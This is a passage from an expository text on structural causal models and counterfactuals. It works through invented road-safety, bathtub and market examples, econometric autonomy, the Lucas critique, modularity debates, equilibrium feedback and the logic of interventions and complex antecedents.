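| half of drivers start wearing belts | *m* = 2 + 0.4*a* − 0.1*b*, *b* = 50 | 10 | 25 | 7 |

While drinking stays at 10, the number of accidents is similar whether the police hold it down to 17 or better brakes reduce it to 15. If drinking then falls to 5, accidents stay at 17 where the police are holding them there, but fall to 10 with better brakes.

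An outside influence can also change a variable without replacing its equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experimenter who hands out random amounts of extra income. People's incomes change, but they depend on wages as before.

### The seat-belt law

Druzdzel and Simon work through the seat-belt law without numbers. They add a variable *b* for belt use and treat it as exogenous. Belts protect people once a crash has happened, so they put *b* only in the death equation. In the table's invented version, *b* is the percentage of drivers who wear belts. When it rises from 0 to 50, *m* falls from 12 to 2 + 10 − 5 = 7. The drinking and accident equations contain neither *b* nor *m*, so *d* and *a* keep their values.

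Nobody could have estimated the coefficient 0.1 from this region's records, because nobody there wore a belt. The estimate would have to come from crash tests or from a country where people already wear belts.

Leaving *b* out of the accident equation is also an assumption. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks. If that happened here, the accident equation might become *a* = 5 + 2*d* + 0.1*b*. Accidents would rise to 30, and *m* would fall only to 9. If every accident involves the same number of people, total deaths are proportional to *a* × *m*, which would fall by a tenth, from 300 to 270, instead of to 175.

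In the algebraically equivalent model, *m* − 0.4*a* + *d* = 12, *a* − 2*d* = 5 and *m* − 0.4*a* = 2, we could not tell which equation a seat-belt law would alter. The choice matters, because subtracting 5 for the belts gives different results:

| Equations altered | *d* | *a* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| only *m* − 0.4*a* + *d* = 12, which becomes 7 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| only *m* − 0.4*a* = 2, which becomes −3 | 15 | 35 | 11 |
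| both | 10 | 25 | 7 |

Altering only one equation implies that seat belts change how much people drink. Altering both gives the right answer, but only someone who already knows that the longer equation is the sum of two mechanisms would think to do this, and that person could use the original model instead.

A forecast differs from a counterfactual about the past in how it treats the error terms. In the region where accidents were 27 and *m* was 13, *m* would have been 8 if half the drivers had worn belts, because we keep that year's errors. Next year's errors are unknown, so the best forecast of *m* is 7, provided that this year's errors don't help predict next year's.

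### Autonomous relations

Economists have long wanted equations that still hold when other parts of a system change. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo 1944), Trygve Haavelmo explained why with the example of a car. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, we could find a precise formula relating its top speed to the position of the gas pedal. We could use the formula to drive at a chosen speed, but it might fail if any working part changed. But the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still describe the unchanged parts.

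Haavelmo called durable relations *autonomous*, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. A relation we derive by combining several others is *confluent*. It depends on all of them, so it can't be more autonomous than any of them. The confluent relation *m* = 4 + 0.8*d* combines the accident and death equations. After carmakers improve the brakes, it still gives 12 deaths per hundred people involved, although the true figure is 8. The death equation still works, since 2 + 0.4 × 15 = 8.

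A confluent relation can even suggest the opposite of the right policy. In Haavelmo's example from monetary theory, firms borrow more than households save whenever banks charge less than a certain "normal" interest rate, and the excess credit raises prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

- excess credit is twice the amount by which the actual rate falls short of the normal rate;
- the price index rises each year by half the excess credit;
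- banks protect themselves by raising their rate each year by a quarter of the excess credit.

Someone who looks only at interest rates and prices will find that the price index rises by two points for every point the banks' rate rises. If the normal rate is 5 percent and the banks charge 3, excess credit is 4, so the index rises by 2 points a year and the banks' rate by 1. Banks that relied on the observed relation would expect to stop inflation by holding their rate steady. But as long as the normal rate was 5, excess credit would still be 4 and prices would keep rising by 2 points a year. The observed relation depended on the banks' old policy, which they would have abandoned by holding their rate steady.

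Haavelmo thought that finding the autonomous relations required "intuition and factual knowledge", and he called it an art. He did not think that a formal test could identify them. He also regarded autonomy as a matter of degree, with a relation being more autonomous if it would hold under more of the structures that an economy might have.

In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz made this relativity part of the definition of structure. He called an equation structural with respect to a class of changes if it stays the same under all of them. The relation *m* = 4 + 0.8*d* is structural with respect to a tax that only reduces drinking, but not with respect to better brakes. If the tax lowers *d* to 5, the relation gives *m* = 8, just as the full model does. The original death equation stays the same under both changes, but not when seat belts are introduced. So we have to ask both whether an equation describes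 a mechanism and what might change that mechanism.

### When past data are enough

Some decisions can be made without structural knowledge. Jacob Marschak showed this in 1953 with the example of a firm that has no competitors and pays a tax on its product. In a version with invented numbers, the firm can sell *q* units at a price of 20 − *q* dollars each. Each unit costs $2 to make and is taxed $2. Profit is therefore (20 − *q*)*q* − 4*q*, or 16*q* − *q*². A manager who has tried various levels of output can fit this formula to the firm's accounts without knowing anything about buyers or costs. As long as the tax stays the same, the formula is all the manager needs to find the best output, which is 8 units, for a profit of $64.

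Now suppose the government announces a tax of $6 per unit. If the tax was $6 in earlier, otherwise similar years, the manager can consult the records from those years. If it has always been $2, the manager has to reason that the tax will take $4 more per unit while demand and production costs stay the same. Profit then becomes 12*q* − *q*², and the best output is 6 units, for a profit of $36. Continuing to produce 8 units would yield a profit of only $32.

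As long as only the tax changes, the manager still doesn't need to know the whole structure, and doesn't have to work out how the 16 in the old formula combines the price buyers would pay, the production cost and the tax.

Todd and Wolpin (2023) make a similar distinction for public programs. Researchers can evaluate an existing program by comparing people with and without it, or the same people before and after. To evaluate an untried program with a structural model, they have to assume that the structure will stay the same.

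### How changed expectations alter the equations

Marschak's manager assumed that buyers would respond to prices as before, but governments often can't make the same assumption about the public, as Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He was criticizing the large models economists used to compare policies, and acknowledged that Marschak and others had anticipated much of the criticism.

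The equations in those models described how much people consume, invest and produce. People make these decisions partly by looking ahead, so the equations' coefficients depend on what people expect, which depends on how the government usually behaves. When the government adopts a new policy and people understand it, they change their decisions, and the old coefficients no longer describe what they do.

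Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the resulting error can be. The dollar amounts here are invented, but the rates are his. A firm can buy a machine for $100. The machine loses 15 percent of its value each year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14 percent. Owning the machine for a year costs $29, because the firm gives up $114, including interest, and ends up with a machine worth $85.

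If the government introduces a permanent 10 percent credit, new and used machines both become a tenth cheaper. The cost of having one for a year falls by $2.90, to $26.10.

Now suppose the credit comes and goes. It never lasts more than a year, and after a year without it there is one chance in five that it will return. When the credit is available, the firm buys the machine for $90. A year later the machine is worth $85, because new ones cost $100 again, so using it for the year costs $17.60. When there is no credit, using the machine for a year costs $30.70 on average, because the credit may return and reduce the machine's value further. The credit now lowers the cost by $13.10, about four and a half times as much as when it was permanent.

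Lucas found the same ratio for the effect on how much equipment firms want, assuming they adjust within a year. A study that treated the temporary credit as permanent would badly underestimate its effect, even if every coefficient in its investment equation were correct for permanent credits.

The same problem affects predictions about inflation. Suppose that businesses produce half a percent more than usual for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expected. If businesses have long expected 2 percent, economists will find that extra output, in percent, equals half the inflation rate, minus 1. According to this formula, steady inflation of 6 percent would raise output by 2 percent indefinitely. But once businesses expect 6 percent, they produce nothing extra. The 1 in the formula is half of the 2 percent inflation they used to expect, so it changes when their expectations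 change.

Lucas did not deny that the old models could make good short-term forecasts. He thought economists could also compare policies that the government announced and the public understood, provided they modeled how people's behavior depended on the policy. But he saw no way to forecast the effects of a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

His argument shows that coefficients can change with policy, but researchers have to investigate case by case how much they change. A seat belt restrains a driver in the same way whether or not the driver expected the law, but that expectation may affect how fast the driver chooses to go.

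### Changing one mechanism at a time

These predictions depend on modularity. Even if we knew exactly how seat belts altered the death equation, we could not predict the outcome if the law might also change the other two equations in unknown ways.

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward argued in 1999 that a set of equations that correctly and fully represents a causal structure should be modular, because each equation should describe a distinct mechanism. If we cannot interfere with one supposed mechanism without disrupting another, it is unclear why we should count them as two. Hausman and Woodward also connected modularity with the idea that we can use causes to control their effects. If changing how much people drink also changed the accident equation, we could not use the old equation to predict what controlling drinking would achieve.

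Nancy Cartwright objected that modularity often fails. One of her examples is the carburetor, which mixes fuel and air in older car engines. Several causal laws describe how fuel and air move through it, and they depend on the shape of the same chamber, so a mechanic who reshapes the chamber to change one law will change others too. Cartwright thought that many well-designed systems are like this, and that their laws are still causal.

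One reply uses Hausman and Woodward's definition of modularity, which requires only that when someone sets a variable within some range of values, the equations for the other variables continue to hold. Reshaping the chamber is not a way of setting a variable in the original equations, but injecting extra fuel through a thin tube might be, and this could leave the chamber's shape and the other laws unchanged.

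This reply works for predictions about setting a variable, but not for predictions about changing a coefficient, because coefficients in different equations often depend on the same parts of the system. The better brakes might make cars heavier, for instance, and heavier cars might protect the people inside them. The death equation would then change along with the accident equation. Many policies redesign a system in this way, so Cartwright's objection remains serious for them.

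According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright also objected that accounts based on interventions confuse what causal claims mean with one way of testing them. The encyclopedia's response is that a claim about an intervention can be true even if nobody can carry out the intervention, and that other kinds of evidence can support the claim. But someone who can't interfere with one mechanism at a time can't directly check that the others would stay the same.

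### Which actions count as interventions

When an experiment does not turn out as a model predicted, someone who wants to save the model can say that the experimenter must have changed more than one mechanism. If this excuse is always available, no experiment can refute the model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, analyze the problem by distinguishing *actions*, which people perform in the world, from *interventions*, which are operations in a model. A model gives no testable prediction about an action until somebody specifies which intervention, if any, the action corresponds to.

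They illustrate this with a dialogue between Omar, who has measured two correlated quantities *A* and *B*, and Sofia, who is sure that *A* causes *B*. Sofia predicts that if Omar sets *B* to 5, *A* will still vary around 0 as usual. Omar tries something that makes *B* equal to 5, but *A* becomes 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on *A* as well. When he tries something else and *A* varies around 0 as usual, she declares that her prediction was right.

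Someone who believed that *B* causes *A* could argue in the same way. Given the correlation in the example, that person would expect *A* to average 2.5 when *B* is 5, and could dismiss Omar's last attempt by saying that it must have interfered with *A*. If both sides accept an action as an intervention on *B* only when it produces the result they predicted, no experiment can settle the dispute.

This circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four plausible requirements for matching actions with interventions:

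- If an action has the same results as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a particular intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeler is considering.
- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the model's diagram rules out.

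They prove that only the circular way of matching satisfies all four, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Under that way of matching, every model that fits the data from the undisturbed system passes every experimental test.

One solution is to drop the first requirement and recognize only interventions that make a variable completely independent of its usual causes. Jørgensen and colleagues use this approach to reject a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL cholesterol, which can affect the heart differently, so the result of changing the total depends on which kind changes. But if an action completely fixes one variable and only partly influences another, this approach can lead us to reject a model that could describe the action's results well.

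Before the seat-belt law is passed, officials could agree that passing it, including the publicity and the police checks, counts as setting *b* to 50 and changing nothing else. If accidents then rise from 25 to 30, and normal variation cannot explain the increase, they have to reject some part of the model, such as the assumption that belts have no effect on how people drive. Without that agreement, they could keep the model by attributing the increase to the publicity.

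## Systems in equilibrium and systems with feedback

In the free market described earlier, buyers want *q* = 100 − 4*p* and sellers offer *q* = 20 + 4*p*. Simon's algorithm leaves price and quantity unordered in a single block, but it still orders that block relative to other variables. If rain affects what sellers can offer, rain comes before both price and quantity, and if sales tax revenue depends on both, it comes after them.

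### What "if the price were higher" leaves open

Suppose somebody claims that people would have bought less if the price had been 12 instead of 10. Whether this is true depends on why the price would have been higher. If sellers had offered 16 fewer units at every price, the price would have been 12 and sales would have fallen from 60 to 52. If buyers had wanted 16 more units at every price, the price would also have been 12, but sales would have risen to 68.

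Blom and colleagues allow for this in their definition of an intervention, which requires naming both the variable to be set and the equation that its new value replaces. Replacing the supply equation with *p* = 12 gives sales of 52, while replacing the demand equation gives 68. In Pearl's models, naming the variable is enough only because the modeler has already assigned an equation to it.

We can also ask how the market reaches its equilibrium. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) describes a common way to interpret equations that depend on one another, as rules for calculating each period's values from the previous period's. Suppose that farmers decide how much to grow based on last year's price, and that this year's price is the one at which the whole crop sells. After a year at 12, they bring 68 units to market, which sell only at a price of 8. The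 next year they bring 52, which sell at 12. The price keeps alternating between 12 and 8 and never settles at 10, the only price that solves both equations.

Now suppose that traders raise the price gradually while buyers want more than sellers offer, and lower it while buyers want less. This time the price settles at 10. At each moment, the price determines how much buyers want and how much sellers offer, and the difference between the two determines how the price changes next. These events have a clear order, but we can't see it from the final values alone.

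### The bathtub

In other systems the algorithm does find an order at equilibrium, but it is not the order in which things happen. Iwasaki (1988) gives the example of a bathtub with the faucet running and the drain open. With invented numbers, the equations might be:

- inflow = 10 liters a minute
- drain size = 2
- outflow = drain size × pressure at the bottom
- water level in centimeters = 4 × pressure
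- outflow = inflow

The last equation holds only when the water level has stopped changing. The algorithm starts with the inflow and the drain size, which each have their own equation. It then solves for the outflow (10), the pressure (5) and the level (20), in that order. The causal order therefore runs from inflow to outflow to pressure to level, and the drain size comes directly before pressure.

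The algorithm's order is correct for an equilibrium model, although it seems backward. Water coming in raises the level, which raises the pressure, which pushes more water out. But if we halve the drain size to 1, the level keeps changing until the outflow is 10 again, which requires a pressure of 10 and a level of 40. The smaller drain changes the final pressure and level, but not the final outflow. Iwasaki concludes that the equilibrium outflow cannot depend on either of them.

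The order that seemed natural describes what happens as the system moves toward equilibrium. Suppose the level rises 0.2 centimeters per minute for each liter per minute by which inflow exceeds outflow.

| Time | Level | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| just before we halve the drain size | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| just after | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 minutes later | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 28 minutes later | 35 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
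| several hours later | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The two orders differ because no part of the bathtub directly makes the outflow match the inflow. The equation "outflow = inflow" comes from the mechanism that controls the level, which rises when more water comes in than goes out and falls when less does. Once the level stops changing, all that remains of this mechanism is that equation, which does not contain the level. The algorithm therefore uses it to find the outflow and must find the level from a different equation.

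*Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (Dash, 2003) uses a version in which the outflow depends on the square root of the pressure. Halving the drain size then quadruples the final pressure instead of doubling it, but the causal order is the same and the outflow still returns to 10.

### How the order changes with the time scale

According to Iwasaki, the 1966 paper by Simon and Rescher already defined a self-contained set of differential equations, which give the rates at which variables change. If each equation has a single rate on its left side, we can treat the equation as the mechanism for the variable that changes at that rate. That variable then depends directly on the variables on the right side.

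Iwasaki extended the method to models that mix the two kinds of equation, and published further work on it with Simon in 1994. In a mixed model, slow mechanisms have differential equations and fast ones have ordinary equations. The pressure in a bathtub adjusts almost at once, but the level takes many minutes, so we replace "outflow = inflow" with an equation for the rate at which the level changes:

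rate of change of level = 0.2 × (inflow − outflow)

To find the order at a given moment, we treat the level as fixed at its current value and run the algorithm. The level then comes before the pressure, which comes before the outflow. The inflow and outflow determine how fast the level is changing, and therefore its later values. This is a feedback loop, but no variable determines its own value at the same moment.

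Which equations should be differential depends on the period we are interested in. We can treat the level as constant over one second, while over a day we can assume it is always at equilibrium. In *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, Weinberger concludes from this that even which variables count as exogenous may vary with the time scale.

Dash showed in a simulation that the time scale also affects what researchers would infer from data. In this version the pressure and the outflow also take time to adjust, though less than the level does. For each of 29 points in time, Dash simulated 10,000 bathtubs and gave their readings to a program that infers causal diagrams from statistical dependence, repeating this 50 times. At first, the program usually found no arrows. A little later it found an arrow from level to pressure, and then also arrows from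 pressure and drain size to outflow. Much later it found the equilibrium order. For a long stretch in between, it found none of these four diagrams.

### Intervening before or after the system settles

Researchers often build a causal model from a system that has settled and use it to predict what an intervention would do. Dash asked whether this gives the same answer as intervening first and then waiting for the system to settle again.

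For the bathtub, it may not. Suppose that the drain size is 2 and somebody uses a hose to keep the level at 30. In the equilibrium order the level comes last, so fixing it should not affect anything else, and we would predict a pressure of 5 and an outflow of 10. But with a level of 30 the pressure is 7.5, so 15 liters a minute flow out, 10 of them from the faucet and 5 from the hose. (Pouring in a bucket of water just once would make no difference in the end, because the level would sink back to 20. Equilibrium models describe the effects of lasting changes.)

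Dash's main example is a gas in a cylinder, under a movable piston with a weight on top. At equilibrium the weight determines the force on the bottom of the piston, which determines the pressure of the gas. The pressure and the temperature together determine the height of the piston. If we pin the piston in place, the pins carry any extra weight, and the pressure depends only on the temperature and the height. The equilibrium model still implies, wrongly, that a heavier weight would mean a higher pressure.

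A different intervention has the opposite effect from the one the equilibrium model predicts. In that model, a greater force on the bottom of the piston means a higher pressure and therefore a lower piston, so somebody who wants to lower the piston might push up on it from below with a movable platform. If the force is greater than the weight, the piston accelerates upward and out of the cylinder. The system reaches no new equilibrium, and we could not learn this from the equilibrium model. Nobody would make this mistake with a piston, but Dash asks us to imagine that the height stood for the level of cancer in a population.

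Not every equilibrium model has this problem. Dash proved that if a variable is *self-regulating*, meaning that its rate of change depends directly on its own value, it makes no difference whether we intervene before or after it settles. In the simulated bathtub, the pressure is self-regulating because it moves toward the value that suits the current level, and moves faster when it is further from that value. The level is not self-regulating, because its rate of change depends only on the two flows. It affects itself only through the pressure and the outflow.

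For a class of models with this indirect kind of feedback, Dash also proved that the two procedures always produce different causal structures and that intervening on certain variables makes the system unstable. We could make the bathtub unstable by replacing the drain with a pump that removes exactly 8 liters a minute. The level would rise by 0.4 centimeters a minute until the tub overflowed.

### Keeping equations and variables apart

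Blom and colleagues trace the disagreement to a loss of information. If we remember that "outflow = inflow" came from the mechanism for the level, we can replace that equation when we fix the level at 30. The remaining equations then give the correct pressure of 7.5 and outflow of 15. As long as we keep track of which equation belonged to which variable, we get the same result whether we intervene before or after setting the rates of change to zero.

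They therefore use a graph with a separate point for each variable and each equation, and a line between each equation and every variable that appears in it. They match equations with variables as in Nayak's faster method, but the arrows now run to each equation from the other variables in it, and from the equation to the variable matched with it. Each equation and its matched variable form a cluster, and clusters that lie on a loop of arrows merge.

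In the free market, either way of matching produces a loop, so price, quantity and both equations form one cluster. In the bathtub at equilibrium, only one matching is possible, and it produces five clusters, each with one equation and one variable. The equation "outflow = inflow" is paired with the outflow, and the equation linking level and pressure is paired with the level.

We follow the arrows from an equation to see what a change in it could affect. Suppose we move the bathtub to the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. The level is now 24 times the pressure instead of 4 times. The arrow from this equation leads only to the level, so once the water has settled, the pressure is still 5 and the outflow still 10. The level rises to 120 centimeters, if the tub is deep enough.

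Setting a variable is more complicated because the result depends on which equation we replace. There are at least three ways to keep the level at 30:

| What keeps the level at 30 | Equation replaced | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hose that adds or removes water | outflow = inflow | 7.5 | 15 |
| constant adjustment of the drain | drain size = 2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| control of the strength of gravity | level = 4 × pressure | 5 | 10 |

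We can read the effects in the last row from the graph because the level and the replaced equation are in the same cluster. For the other two, we have to change the equations and run the algorithm again.

Iwasaki and Simon drew a graph with only the variables and called it the causal graph. Blom and colleagues consider this name a mistake, because such a graph doesn't show which of these interventions it describes. It does show which variables are statistically independent. For example, among many settled bathtubs whose faucets and drains vary independently, knowing the size of a drain would not help predict the outflow. Mooij's 2026 paper also uses graphs with separate points for variables and equations.

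These results hold only if the equations in each cluster have exactly one solution for the variables in it, both before and after the change. Simon had required something stronger, a unique solution for every subset of the equations. Even the weaker condition can fail in several ways:

- An equation such as *x*² = 4 has two solutions, so the order in which we solve the equations does not tell us which value *x* will have.
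- Without gravity, the level has no effect on the pressure, so the pressure can't tell us the level.
- With the pump, the outflow has to be 8 and also equal the inflow of 10, so there is no solution.

In some chemical systems, the final concentrations also depend on the starting amounts. The equilibrium equations don't include this dependence, so the modeler has to add it.

### Effects that disappear

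When we halve the drain size, the outflow falls to 5 and then returns to 10, although the drain stays small. Biologists call this pattern *perfect adaptation*, in which a lasting change in an input affects a variable only temporarily. Blom and Mooij (2021) study it in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*.

One of their examples is a viral infection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the immune response grows whenever there are more than 50 infected cells and weakens whenever there are fewer, so it can settle only at exactly 50. If the body starts producing more of the cells that the virus attacks, the number of infected cells rises at first, but the immune response then grows until the number is back to 50. In the end there are more healthy cells and a stronger immune response, but the same number of infected cells.

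In the earlier road-safety example, extra ambulances exactly cancelled the effect of drunk driving on the death rate only because the coefficients happened to have the right values. Perfect adaptation does not require such a coincidence. The outflow returns to 10 whatever the size of the drain, provided that the water settles.

Blom and Mooij show how to detect perfect adaptation from a model's equations without simulating it. They draw one graph for the system while it is changing and another for the system at equilibrium. If a path of arrows leads from the input to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly. The test assumes that a path in the first graph produces at least a temporary effect. It also misses some cases. For example, it detects perfect adaptation in a simple enzyme reaction only after the equations are rewritten.

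Perfect adaptation can mislead researchers who try to infer causes from systems in equilibrium. Programs that infer causal diagrams from measurements of proteins in cells sometimes draw arrows opposite to the direction biologists expect. Blom and Mooij suggest perfect adaptation as one possible reason, though they do not claim their model of the proteins is realistic.

Engineers build feedback into machines to keep a variable steady. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* uses Iwasaki and Simon's method to analyze the Watt governor, which lets less steam into an engine when the engine speeds up. If the governor works well, the engine's load has little lasting effect on its speed. An engineer who concluded from this that load never affects speed would be wrong, because load would affect speed if the governor were removed.

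### Ranking facts when the order depends on time

Simon and Rescher's rule can give different answers depending on which causal order we use. Suppose the drain had been half its size. In the equilibrium order, the outflow comes before the pressure and level, so we hold the outflow at 10 and conclude that the pressure and level would have been twice as high. In the order for a single moment, the level and pressure come before the outflow, so we hold them fixed and conclude that the outflow would have been 5. The first answer is correct if the drain has been small for hours, and the second if it has only just become small.

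After 14 minutes, neither answer is correct, because the level, the pressure and the outflow have all changed. We can still apply the rule if we date each fact. The level when the drain changed comes before all the later values, so we keep it and calculate the others from the differential equation. Simon and Rescher's definition of a dynamic structure allows this, which a list of undated facts would not.

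Suppositions about the level cause more trouble. Under the finer ranking we tried in the farm example, each law ranks just above the fact about the variable it determines. At equilibrium, the law that determines the level is the one linking it to the pressure. If we suppose that the level had been 30, we therefore give up that law and keep the outflow of 10, as if somebody had changed the strength of gravity. To get the right answer for the hose, we have to give up "outflow = inflow" instead, and we can learn that only from the model of how the level changes over time.

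In the market, where neither law has priority, the rule implies only that sales would have been either 52 or 68 if the price had been 12. This answer is reasonable when the question doesn't specify what raised the price.

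## Antecedents with "or" and "not", and the logic of interventions

The antecedent "if the price had been 12" specifies a variable and its value, though not what raised the price. Some antecedents specify less. In the road model, we might ask what the death rate would have been if drinking had been 5 *or* accidents had been 17, or if drinking had *not* been 10. We can't tell which equation to delete in the first case, or what to replace the drinking equation with in the second.

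Pearl's definition does not cover such antecedents. Lassiter concedes in *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals* that this may not matter for some kinds of modeling. But a theory of what counterfactuals mean in ordinary language has to cover them to compete with the similarity account, which applies to any antecedent.

### The logic of simple interventions

Galles and Pearl, in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), studied the general laws that hold for the antecedents Pearl's definition does cover. Write *Y*(*x*) for the value of *Y* after we set *X* to *x*, and *Y*(*x*, *w*) for its value after we also set *W* to *w*. The laws are:

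- *Effectiveness:* *X*(*x*) = *x*. A variable has the value we set it to.
- *Composition:* if *W*(*x*) = *w*, then *Y*(*x*, *w*) = *Y*(*x*). Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway makes no difference to the others.
- *Reversibility:* if *Y*(*x*, *w*) = *y* and *W*(*x*, *y*) = *w*, then *Y*(*x*) = *y*. If setting *W* to *w* makes *Y* equal *y*, and setting *Y* to *y* makes *W* equal *w*, then *Y* equals *y* even if we set neither.

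In the road model, setting drinking at 20 leads to 45 accidents and a death rate of 20. By composition, the death rate is still 20 if we set drinking at 20 and also set accidents at 45.

Galles and Pearl proved that, in models without feedback, every other law about these counterfactuals follows from effectiveness and composition once the causal order is given. Both laws also hold on Lewis's account. Effectiveness holds because the closest worlds where *X* is *x* are worlds where *X* is *x*. Composition holds because, if *W* is *w* in all of those worlds, they are also the closest worlds where *X* is *x* and *W* is *w*. So in these models, replacing equations commits us to nothing that Lewis would reject.

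### What feedback changes

Reversibility matters when variables determine one another. In the free market, if we set the price at 10, buyers want 60 units, and if we set the quantity at 60, the supply equation gives a price of 10. It follows that the price is 10 and the quantity is 60 when nobody intervenes. The inference holds because these are the only values that solve both equations.

Reversibility fails on Lewis's account. Suppose that Ann and Ben go to parties only together, and that both stayed home last night. If Ann had gone, Ben would have gone, and if Ben had gone, Ann would have gone. Lewis can accept both conditionals, but reversibility would then imply that Ann and Ben were at the party. A causal modeler would say that the equations "Ann goes if and only if Ben goes" and "Ben goes if and only if Ann goes" have two solutions, and that reversibility assumes there is only one.

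There are also laws that hold for Lewis and fail in models with feedback, even when every set of equations has exactly one solution. Suppose three friends follow these rules:

- Ben goes exactly when Ann goes and Cleo does not.
- Cleo goes exactly when Ben goes and Ann does not.
- Ann goes exactly when Cleo goes and Ben does not.

Ann, Ben and Cleo all stay home if left to themselves. If somebody drags Ann along, Ben comes and Cleo doesn't. If somebody drags Ben along, Cleo comes, and if somebody drags Cleo along, Ann comes.

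No ranking of worlds by closeness fits these answers. Ben comes in the closest worlds where Ann does, so some world with Ben is at least as close as any with Ann. Likewise, some world with Cleo is at least as close as any with Ben, and some world with Ann is at least as close as any with Cleo. The closest worlds for all three are therefore equally close. But then the closest worlds with Ann, which contain Ben, are also among the closest worlds with Ben, so Cleo should be in them too. Joseph Halpern showed in 2013 that the two approaches disagree about some models of this kind.

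*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) allows feedback by assigning probabilities directly to combinations of events in the actual world and events in a counterfactual world. The two worlds may share a great deal or nothing. The approach is very general, but the modeler has to specify how the worlds are connected, which is much of what we wanted a rule for counterfactuals to determine.

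### Briggs's rule for complex antecedents

Briggs, in *Interventionist counterfactuals* (2012), extends equation replacement by matching a complex antecedent with several interventions, one for each way of making it true. The counterfactual is true if its consequent holds after each one. We can make "A or B" true by making A true, B true or both true. We can make "drinking was not 10" true by setting drinking to any other value.

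In the road model without error terms, the death rate is 12. If drinking had been 5, the death rate would have been 8. If accidents had been 17, it would have been 8.8, whether or not drinking had also been 5. So if drinking had been 5 or accidents had been 17, the death rate would have been below 9.

This rule validates *simplification*, the step from "if A or B, then C" to "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The step usually sounds right, but it can lead to a false conclusion if we may also replace an antecedent with a logically equivalent one. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg explain this in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, using an argument that goes back to Kit Fine in 1975. "I strike the match" is equivalent to "I strike the match, or I soak it and strike it". So from "if I struck the match, it would light" we get "if I struck the match, or soaked it and struck it, it would light".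 Simplification then yields "if I soaked the match and struck it, it would light", which is false.

Briggs rejects the replacement step. The longer antecedent corresponds to interventions that include soaking the match, but the shorter one does not. The two conditionals can therefore differ in truth value even though their antecedents are logically equivalent.

Modus ponens, the step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", also fails. In Pearl's firing squad, the captain signaled, riflemen A and B both fired, and the prisoner died. To evaluate "If A had fired, then the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not signaled", we first set A's shot to the value it already has. By composition this changes no values, but it deletes the equation that made A's shot depend on the signal. If we then take away the signal, A still fires and the prisoner still dies, so the conditional is true. Since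 A did fire, modus ponens would let us conclude that the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not signaled. That conclusion is false, because without the signal neither man would have fired.

Modus ponens is always valid for Lewis, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. On Briggs's account it can fail, but only when the consequent contains another conditional. This failure is less alarming than it sounds, because the English sentence does seem to be about a rifleman who fires whatever the captain does.

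The rule for "or" is harder to defend. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, complain that Briggs does not justify it and concedes that most authors reject simplification. In a well-known counterexample about the Second World War, we may accept that if Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. But we would not infer that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis.

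### Premise semantics and a light with two switches

Another approach starts from sentences instead of equations, so it has no trouble accepting complex antecedents. In *premise semantics*, which Frank Veltman and Angelika Kratzer developed in the 1970s and 1980s, we judge a counterfactual as follows:

1. List the facts that matter, which serve as premises.
2. Find each largest set of these premises that is compatible with the antecedent and the laws.
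3. Accept the counterfactual if its consequent follows from the antecedent, the laws and any one of these sets, whichever we choose.

Kratzer proposed adding "as many facts to the antecedent as consistency permits". This is close to Rescher's procedure with only two ranks, one for laws and one for facts, and it answers Goodman's question about which facts to combine with the antecedent. It is also a version of the similarity account, because we get the same verdicts if we count one world as closer than another when the first preserves every premise the second does and more. Lewis worked out the connection in 1981.

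The procedure goes wrong in a simple case. A hallway has a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on whenever both switches are up or both are down. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on. If switch A were down, the light would be off.

The premises are that switch A is up, switch B is up and the light is on. Supposing that A is down rules out the first. We cannot keep both of the others, because the light is off when the switches differ. If we keep "B is up", the light is off, but if we keep "the light is on", B must be down. So premise semantics implies only that the light would be off or B would be down. Vladimir Lifschitz introduced the example in 1990, and Katrin Schulz used it in 2007 against a theory Veltman published in 2005.

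The two-switch case is a purer version of Goodman's match example. The light and the two switches play the same role in the law, since any two of the three facts determine the third. The logic of the law therefore gives no reason to keep the position of switch B and give up the state of the light. That choice depends on knowing that flipping a switch affects the light and that unscrewing the bulb doesn't move a switch.

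Schulz therefore admitted as premises only the facts from which the rest can be worked out in the causal direction, here the positions of the switches. Stefan Kaufmann proposed in 2013 that we may keep a fact only if we also keep the facts about everything it causally depends on. The light being on depends on A being up, so we have to give up both. Kaufmann's condition also handles Jones's hat. We can't keep the fact that he is wearing it while supposing fine weather, because we would have to keep the bad weather too. Paolo Santorio's version first filters the premises in light of the antecedent and then reasons from the single set that remains.

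### Testing "or" against "not both"

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, used the same light to test complex antecedents. If each switch must be either up or down, "switch A or switch B is down" is logically equivalent to "switch A and switch B are not both up". They showed people in the United States a wiring diagram with both switches up and the light on, and asked each to judge one of five counterfactuals as true, false or indeterminate.

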